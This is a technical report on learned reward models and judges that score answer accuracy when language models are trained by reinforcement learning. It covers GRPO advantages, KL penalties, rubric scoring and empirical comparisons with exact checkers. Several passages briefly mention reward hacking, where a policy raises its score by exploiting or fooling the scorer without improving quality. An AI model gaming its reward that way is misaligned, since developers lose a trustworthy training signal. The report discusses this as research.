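# Using a separate reward model to score answer accuracy when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

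## How a separate scorer supplies the reward

In supervised training, a language model imitates finished answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own. Each answer receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests on it. For many others, nobody can write such a program, so developers have a second model rate the answers. It is still an open question how far these learned ratings can replace knowledge of the right answer.

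In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, and the scorer is the model that rates its answers. The scorer gives each answer a number, called the accuracy score, which is treated as a measure of correctness. An exact checker is a program that tests an answer or compares it with a known solution. The policy and scorer are normally separate networks, so a training step changes the policy but not the scorer.

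### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to each question in a batch. The answers differ because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance. The scorer gives each answer a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same question. If the advantage is positive, the update makes every token of that answer somewhat more probable in its context, and if it is negative, less probable. The updated policy then answers the next batch of questions.

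The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns what reward to expect at each point in an answer. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves much of the memory and computation. Group sizes have fallen from 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* to 16 in the first DeepSeek-R1 runs and often 8 in recent experiments. GRPO also clips the update so that one batch cannot shift the probability of any token too far.

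When the reward is a single number for the whole answer, every token gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a faulty step in a highly rated answer more likely, along with the rest of the answer.

### One step with four answers

Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the policy writes four answers. Answer A explains that ice is less dense than liquid water because its molecules form an open lattice. Answer B is fluent but wrong, claiming that freezing traps air bubbles. Answer C is a clumsy fragment, "less dense than water". Answer D claims that cold things rise. The scorer gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the mean of 0.55 from each score gives advantages of +0.35, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.35.

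Adding 0.1 to every score raises the mean to 0.65 but leaves the advantages unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores within the group. A scorer can therefore score answers far too high or far too low without affecting training, as long as it errs by the same amount on every answer to a question.

Some of these differences are wrong. B, the false air-bubble explanation, has an advantage of +0.15, and C, the correct fragment, has −0.15, so the training step makes B more likely and C less likely. A perfectly accurate scorer would have given rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and therefore advantages of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The learned scores still do some good, since A gains more than C loses.

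If all four answers are wrong, an exact checker scores them all zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A scorer with graded ratings will usually still rank the four, and the policy will move towards whichever wrong answer it rates highest.

GRPO in its original form adds one operation. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

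$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\text{mean}(r)$ and $\text{std}(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.27, so the advantages become roughly +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. Doubling every score now changes nothing either.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, because their rewards vary little. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, gives the example of a group split seven to one, whose advantages the division inflates more than those of an evenly split group. The problem is worse with a learned scorer, because the division can amplify noise in the scores.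 The gaps between scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 may be pure noise, yet after division the top and bottom answers have advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, larger than in the example where the scores ran from 0.9 down to 0.2.

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that uses the difference from the mean without dividing it by the standard deviation. It also removes a second bias, which comes from averaging over answer length and reduces the penalty on long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO has not become standard. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training on imperfect rewards, still divides by the standard deviation, for example.

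### The penalty for drift

Most versions of the loop contain a second force, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the scorer's rating of answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write answer A, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. This lowers A's reward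 from 0.9 to 0.67, below the reward for an answer that scored 0.7 and whose probability has not changed. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward so that it does not affect the advantages.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the scorer was trained on. The second purpose matters more here. A scorer is a statistical model, so there is little reason to trust it on answers unlike any in its training sample. An exact checker doesn't have this limitation, and Liu and colleagues concluded that training against one can omit the penalty.

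In practice, settings follow this logic only loosely. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty coefficient (0.001) even where rules supplied the reward, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Among runs with learned judges, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.1, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trains with no effective penalty.

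### Kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in their training data and in the input they receive when they rate an answer. The last row of the table shows the exact checker for comparison.

| Scorer | Learns from | Has access to | Gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | choices between two answers | question, answer | a number with no fixed zero |
| Correctness classifier | answers with right/wrong labels | question, answer | a probability of being right |
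| Judge with a reference | general training, sometimes verdicts of a larger judge | question, answer, correct answer | a verdict or its probability |
| Reference-free judge | general training, sometimes practice in judging | question, answer, perhaps a rubric | a rating or weighted total |
| Exact checker | nothing | answer, known solution or tests | usually 0 or 1 |

The preference model is the oldest of these in language-model training. People (or other models) look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a network that outputs a single number per answer, using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss that training minimises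 is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of 1 to about 73%, a lead of 2 to about 88%. If the preferred answer leads by 1 the loss is 0.31; if it trails by 1 the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Chess players will recognise the principle from Elo ratings, an analogy that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, drew themselves.

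The loss contains only differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. This does no harm in GRPO, for the reason shown above. However, the score predicts which answer a rater would choose, and raters can choose an inaccurate one, such as the answer about air bubbles.

A correctness classifier targets truth more directly. It is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and it outputs a probability $p$ that an answer is right. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss as the cross-entropy $-[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)]$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p$ is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. Somebody must know the correct answers to make the labels, but the trained classifier can rate answers to new questions without them. A process reward model is a finer-grained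 variety that rates each step of the reasoning, but it requires labels for each step.

A generative judge is a language model that reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict in words or digits, which the developer converts into a reward. Judging is easier when the model also receives the correct answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked such a judge to output 1 or 0 depending on whether the end of a response matched an expert's reference answer, and used the model's probability for that digit as a graded reward. They first used a judge with 72 billion parameters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 of its verdicts on answers that a policy had written during training, which required no new human labels.

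This judge mostly checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to a reference answer. On college-level exam questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly in their verdicts (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.88). Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth. Without the reference, the judge must work out for itself whether the answer is right, which Su and colleagues describe as no easier than finding the first mistake in it.

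A judge without a reference can score an answer on overall impression or against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric-based reward as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. For the ice question, a rubric might award 5 points for stating that ice is less dense than water, 3 for explaining the lattice, and −4 for invoking trapped air. A then scores 8, C scores 5, D scores 0 and B scores −4, which corrects the mistaken order of B and C. This correction depends on the rubric writer's knowledge of physics. A model writing the rubric may lack such knowledge. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of machine-written rubrics, includes a medical case in which an unsupported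 inference scored higher under the rubric than an answer that kept to the evidence.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the exact checker as a special case of rubric scoring, with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", that a program decides. But an exact checker and a learned scorer behave differently in training. The checker applies the same test throughout, however much the policy's style changes. It may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, and it accepts a correct result that faulty reasoning reached by luck, but these faults come from a rule that a developer can read. A learned scorer's rating is a prediction, and the features of the answer that determine it are mostly hidden.

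### From preferences to exact checks

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned a reward function from their choices, and the agent trained against that function. The team asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour nobody had a ready formula for, with about an hour of human time.

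Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with a public set of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, were preferred 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

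The scorers in all this work predicted human preferences. Scorers for correctness developed separately. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school problems, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a classifier on the labels. They used the classifier to pick one of 100 generated solutions at test time, not as a reward for training the generator. This improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Performance began to fall with more than 400 candidates, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wider search turns up solutions that fool the classifier. Reinforcement learning may carry the same risk, because it also searches for highly rated answers, and for much longer.

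*DeepSeekMath* used a learned scorer for mathematics, trained on labels from rule-based judgements of correctness. A year later, DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning, whether for whole answers or for single steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a policy, R1-Zero, trained only on rule-based rewards: a match with the known answer for mathematics, test cases for code, and a small format check. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking (gains in reward without gains in quality) in large runs, and because retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the pipeline.

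DeepSeek still used learned scorers for the finished R1 where it had no rule to use instead, although the decision is sometimes remembered as a rejection of them altogether. It trained a preference model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs and a safety classifier on 106,000 labelled responses. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

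### Tasks without a checker

That is still roughly the division of labour in 2026. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the dominant method for reasoning. But exact checkers can score fewer questions than the prominence of mathematics and code suggests. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify, and the share was 45.4% across many subjects. Research plans and health advice have no such answer key.

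Training produces too many answers for people to rate them all. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Christiano and colleagues had already explained that they learned a reward function because direct human feedback on everything an agent does costs far too much.

So developers working on such tasks must choose between kinds of learned scorer, and rubrics are becoming more common. Shan and Shao attribute this to the opacity of a single preference score, which doesn't show why one answer beat another, whereas developers can inspect and adjust separate criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and replaces the conventional scalar reward model with a rubric-guided generative judge for the rest. Rubrics are also useful where an answer key exists, because a binary check ignores the reasoning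 behind a result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones in the same training did better than using either alone.

Using a separate scorer adds computation to training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trained on HealthBench, a set of health questions with a rubric for each, using 120 questions and 8 answers per question in every batch. Its judge handled three criteria per call, so a rubric of twelve criteria would take four calls per answer, or 3,840 calls for a batch in which every rubric was that long.

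One recent experiment suggests that, under good conditions, a judge without the answers can train a policy to be right more often. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a mathematics model on the ratings of such a judge and compared the outcome with training on the answer key and on random rewards. With the judge, the policy solved 31 test problems that the base model had failed in all four attempts, and lost 15 others. Training on the answer key gained 32 and lost 12, while training on random rewards gained 25 and lost 22. This comparison was possible because mathematics has an answer key. For health advice or research plans, the trained policy would have had to be evaluated with another judge.

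## What a quality score measures and when it can teach accuracy

Developers use "quality" and "accuracy" for scores that measure different properties of an answer. A score may measure whether the answer is correct, whether people would choose it over another, whether it is generally good (clear, relevant, complete), or how closely it resembles a reference answer. These scores mostly agree on easy questions, where the correct answer is also the one that people like and that resembles the reference. Their disagreements matter in reinforcement learning because training moves the policy towards answers that score highly.

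### One question, four awkward answers

Take the task "write 16/64 in lowest terms", with the reference answer 1/4.

| Answer | Correct | Preferred by people | Good in general | Like the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cross out the 6 in each number. That leaves 1/4." | result yes, argument no | probably, unless they check | no, if reasoning counts | yes |
| "16 and 64 are both powers of 2." | true, but no answer | no | no | no |
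| "A quarter." | yes | perhaps less than "1/4" | yes | in meaning only |
| A tidy derivation that ends in 1/6 | no | often, if they don't check | in form only | no |

An exact checker would give the first answer full marks. The judge that Su and colleagues used would too, because it received only the last step of the solution. Rewarding the answer also rewards crossing out the shared digit, a method that turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

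Developers can have a scorer examine the reasoning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the same network predicted whether a solution's final answer was correct and which step contained the first error. To test whether the flagged steps were real errors, the study had the policy restart each of 800 failed solutions four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3% of the restarts from before the step and 6.9% of those from after it. Around randomly chosen steps, the rates were nearly equal (9.1% and 9.7%). In the main experiment, though, the reward depended only on the prediction about the final answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still earned full credit.

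The second answer, about powers of 2, is a problem for any scorer that checks statements one by one. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) trained separate reward models for the factuality, relevance and completeness of long answers. The powers-of-2 answer would score well on factuality and badly on the other two. A policy trained only on the factuality reward could learn to write safe, true and useless sentences. The wording of the scorer's question can prevent this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, defined its "incorrect" option as a final answer that is wrong, missing or not stated.

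Su and colleagues tried rewarding answers by their Jaccard similarity to a reference answer, which is the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. If the reference is "1/4", the answer "1/4" scores 1, but "The fraction equals 1/4" scores only 0.25 and "A quarter" scores 0, though all three are correct. Training on this reward lowered their policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 43.4% to 41.7%. Training on a cruder reward, which was 1 if the reference appeared anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise, raised it to 57.2%. A graded score can therefore teach less than a yes-or-no score if it measures the wrong property.

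A high rank on a preference leaderboard is weak evidence that a scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones, since a wrong answer can be polished enough to be preferred. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compared its own correctness judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model trained on 26 million preference pairs. On a benchmark of sampled answers labelled right or wrong, the correctness judge scored a right answer above a wrong one in 81% of random pairs, compared with 71% for the preference model. The preference model did better on two benchmarks made of preference pairs, picking the preferred answer in 95.1% of cases on RM-Bench and 89.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 89.1% and 85.2% for the correctness judge. The correctness judge was about three times as large, but size doesn't explain its lead on correctness, since an ordinary judge built on the same base model also reached only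 71%. The preference model was, however, better than the correctness judge at recognising correct answers to code and graduate-level science questions.

### Right answers that a rule rejects

How a learned scorer compares with an exact checker depends on which mistakes are counted. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses 250 mathematics problems that are hard to mark. Half have answers in complicated formats that cause rules to reject correct solutions. The other half are problems that a small language model solved less than 5% of the time and that human experts also considered difficult. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. The paper compares three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to verify answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. Because a reward model outputs a score, not a verdict, an answer counted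 as accepted if its score reached a threshold.

| Checker or scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rules) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| math_verify in the verl library (rules) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| Math-Verify library (rules) | 38.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% | 67.6% |
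| general-verifier (language model) | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% | 71.9% |

The percentages imply that about 386 of the 750 responses were right and 364 wrong. At threshold 1, the reward model accepts roughly 354 right answers and 169 wrong ones. At threshold 7, it accepts 241 right and 66 wrong. The best rule-based checker does better than the reward model at threshold 7, accepting 264 right answers and no wrong ones. It judges 83.7% of all responses correctly, and the reward model doesn't come near that at any of the four thresholds. However, the rule-based checkers have a large advantage because they use the known solution and the reward model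 does not. The three checkers also differ widely, accepting between a tenth and two thirds of the same correct answers, and one of them fails when it has to compare a list with a set.

GRPO compares answers to the same question and applies no threshold, so the more relevant quantity is how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. Plotting the four pairs of acceptance rates and joining them with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.80, meaning a random right answer would outscore a random wrong one about four times in five. That figure pools answers to different questions, and a score of 3 may not mean the same thing for each question, so the rate for two answers to the same question could be higher or lower.

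Tao and colleagues also trained policies on these signals. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate worked solutions and scored 48.2% on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. They then trained it on 2,000 problems. Training on problems that a rule could check raised the score to 58.3% with rule-based rewards and 56.4% with the reward model. Training on problems with answers in flexible formats raised it to 55.1% with the reward model but lowered it slightly, to 47.4%, with rules. The reward model did better here even though it accepts many wrong answers and the rule accepts few, presumably because the rule rejected so much correct work. On two further benchmarks with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o marked against the reference solutions, the two rewards gave nearly equal results after the same training (53.7% for the reward model, 54.2% for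 rules). With a weaker starting model, the gaps were about three points or less, and the reward model led in three of the four comparisons. Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone in most of these tests.

### Judges with a reference, across many subjects

Su and colleagues found a larger advantage for learned scorers in subjects where answers are sentences. They took 638,000 multiple-choice college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and civil engineering. They removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write the answer, and kept the right option as the reference. Their second dataset contained school mathematics problems whose reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, compared with one word in a standard set such as GSM8K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives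 the share of test questions it answered correctly after training with REINFORCE, the simplest of the three algorithms they tried.

| Training signal | School mathematics | College exams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Rule: the answer contains the reference | 57.2% | 24.2% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge, yes or no | 62.7% | 26.6% |
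| 72-billion-parameter judge, probability | 62.3% | 30.3% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, yes or no | 62.5% | 27.3% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, probability | 62.2% | 31.2% |

In mathematics it made no difference whether the judge gave a verdict or a probability, probably because matching two mathematical answers is easy and the judge's probabilities were almost always near 0 or 1. On the college exams the probability helped by about four points, which Su and colleagues attribute to more cautious scores in ambiguous cases. This advantage did not hold with REINFORCE++, another of the three algorithms, where the small judge's probabilities did no better than its verdicts (29.0% and 29.1%) and the large judge's did worse (28.8% and 30.3%).

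Training on more questions widened the gap between the learned judge and the rule. As the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the policy trained on the small judge's verdicts improved from 30.8% to 35.0% on the college exams, while the policy trained on the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, close to its level before any training. The results also depended on the judge's quality. In mathematics, the policy reached 58.8% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge, about four points less than with the 72-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller judge on the larger one's verdicts closed that gap.

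Su and colleagues measured these gains using a single verdict on each test answer from the 72-billion-parameter model, which had also supplied the training rewards or trained the judge that did. A policy that learned to produce wrong answers this model accepts would therefore look more accurate than it is. The model's close agreement with GPT-4o makes this less of a concern, unless the two make the same mistakes. The comparison with rules also relied on a poor rule, which checked whether an answer contained the exact text of a long reference, and a better rule would have been harder to beat.

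### A scorer's accuracy and its policy's accuracy

So far "accuracy" has stood for two quantities. The policy's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. The scorer's accuracy is usually the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the better answer of pair $i$, $y_i^{-}$ the worse one, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example about floating ice, the right answers scored 0.9 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the scorer orders three of them correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.

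Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether a more accurate scorer produces a better policy. Chen and colleagues trained small T5 language models against reward models saved at many stages of training. For factuality, relevance and completeness, the best policies came from reward models of middling accuracy. The researchers suggested that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. The result calls for caution because they judged the policies with three other reward models, which were right in 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% of cases, almost exactly as often as the best reward models under test. Reward models that err in about a quarter of cases provide little evidence about which policy gives the most accurate answers. The experiment also included no very accurate scorer, as the best was right in 77% of cases.

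In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model against each of four reward models of about the same size. The reward models' accuracies on a cleaned set of preference pairs were 46.3%, 70.2%, 72.0% and 78.2%. People then compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. In the same order, the policies won 51%, 58%, 80% and 80% of comparisons and lost 25%, 22%, 8% and 2%. More accurate reward models produced better policies here, although the comparisons tested preference, not correctness, and the reward models came from different developers and differed in more than accuracy. The rewards recorded during training were misleading, because the least accurate reward model gave the highest average reward and the most accurate gave the lowest.

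*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why accuracy alone predicts so little. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy learns from the distances between them. If the scores for the four ice answers changed to 0.5035, 0.4985, 0.5015 and 0.4965, their order and the 75% accuracy would stay the same, but the largest advantage would fall from 0.35 to 0.0035. Without rescaling, each update would be a hundred times smaller.

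They measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean when the policy itself writes the answers:

$$\text{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on question $x$. Their first theorem gives a minimum for the training time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount on any measure, including the true one. This minimum scales as the average variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long. The proof starts from the known fact that, for models that choose tokens by probability, the gradient used to update the model is close to zero if the scores hardly vary. The new part shows that the gradient also cannot grow quickly during training, because its rate of change is small too.

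A second theorem compares two extreme scorers. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to everything else. Training with the perfect ranker can take arbitrarily long, while training with the bad ranker quickly teaches the policy to give the one good answer. The third theorem shows that the best scorer depends on the policy, because the same scorer can give clearly different scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. The last two theorems hold for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and all three assume exact gradients, which are not available in practice.

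In experiments with ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and trained five other reward models to imitate its preferences. They also built a scorer with perfect accuracy and low variance by multiplying the true scores by 0.001 on half of the questions. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with this scorer than with scorers that ordered only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. In the first epochs, it even improved faster with some of these inaccurate scorers than with the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained with inaccurate scorers levelled off sooner and could decline. Across the six scorers, improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted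 improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The experiments compared only six scorers, and the correlation with variance was much weaker in some repetitions (0.41 with a smaller policy, 0.26 when the scorers differed less from one another). The perfect ranker is artificial, because shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half the questions nearly removes those questions from training. The experiments also used a model of human preference as the ground truth, so they apply to correctness only by analogy.

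High variance is not enough without accuracy, either. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers. Training one policy with it raised its own reward by 0.90 and the true reward by 0.27, while training with another reward model raised that model's reward by 0.74 and the true reward by 0.32. Measured accuracy also depends on whose answers are scored. Among the five trained scorers, the one trained only on other models' answers ordered 76% of those answers correctly but only 59% of the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's answers ordered 63% of the other models' answers correctly and 66% of the policy's. A public benchmark would have ranked the first scorer higher, although the second was better for training this policy.

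### What division by the standard deviation repairs

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, seems to correct for low variance. If a scorer's ratings on some question are a thousand times too close together, the division scales them back up. Training with the artificial perfect ranker would then work exactly as well as training with the true reward. Razin and colleagues did not test this. They ran the perfect-ranker experiment with RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide, and used GRPO only with the public reward models.

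The remedy works if the small differences are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) separates a score into the answer's true value and random noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. The standard deviation of the scores is then about $\sqrt{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$, where $\tau$ is the typical size of the noise. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05. If the true values differ by about 0.30, then after dividing by the standard deviation, the real differences are about 0.99 and the noise is 0.16. If the true values differ by only 0.01, the real differences are about 0.20 and the noise is 0.98. Both questions now have the same weight in training, although the policy learns almost nothing but noise from the second. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, derives a matching lower bound on the error in a question's update. After division, this bound is inversely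 proportional to the question's reward variance.

The first of these two studies tested this with a preference model as the scorer. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing tasks. The division made little difference on mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards.

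*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, explains why exact rewards, which are either 0 or 1, can safely be divided by their standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 (one answer differs from the rest) and 0.5 (an even split), so the division can change the relative weight of two questions by a factor of at most 1.51. Graded rewards have no such limit. When the reward was the share of 40 people who had named an item, one person's vote could receive the same advantage as the agreement of all 40. One training run with this kind of reward broke down after about 850 steps, but another, with an added control on length, went well, so the paper treats the fortyfold distortion as a worst case.

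DAPO, another variant of GRPO, drops every group whose scores have a standard deviation of zero, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes. This removes groups in which an exact checker gives every answer the same mark. A learned scorer almost never gives eight identical scores, so the filter would keep its near-ties. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, as Su and colleagues did, is a more suitable compromise. It corrects for a scorer whose ratings are too close together everywhere, while giving little weight to a near-tie on a single question. It doesn't help when the scores don't distinguish between the policy's answers, because rescaling can't add information that the scores lack.

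### Changing only the reward

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a reference-free scorer can teach accuracy. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B several times on 5,584 competition-style mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. Every run used the same questions in the same order, with eight answers per question and 100 training steps. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group average, with no further scaling. One run used the answer key for the reward. Another used a coin toss, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve in mathematics even when the rewards are random.

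The 26-billion-parameter scorer reads the problem and the solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. The study asks each question with the options in both orders and averages the results, which removes a preference for the first or second option. It then adjusts the probabilities with two constants fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. So the method needs some known answers, but none to the training problems. Another run took its reward from the next-word probabilities of an ordinary judge, a language model with the same base, prompt and adjustment.

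| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Scorer under test | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

On the 500 test problems of MATH500, training with the scorer raised accuracy by 4.65 points, compared with 4.75 for the answer key and 0.65 for the coin toss. The evaluation used reference answers throughout, which avoids the weakness of studies that use one learned judge to mark the work of another. The 95% interval for the difference between the scorer and the answer key runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so the key could still be better by about a third of the whole gain. The scorer's lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary judge is within the noise, since a second evaluation of the same model came out almost a point lower than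 the first. The two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each, so single results there mean little.

The gain was largest on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, which had the most room for improvement. Accuracy there rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The policy's solutions also grew from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056, close to the 1,049 reached with the answer key, whereas they hardly grew with the coin toss or the ordinary judge. Longer answers can be a sign that a policy is exploiting its scorer, but the answer key is an exact reward and it produced nearly the same increase.

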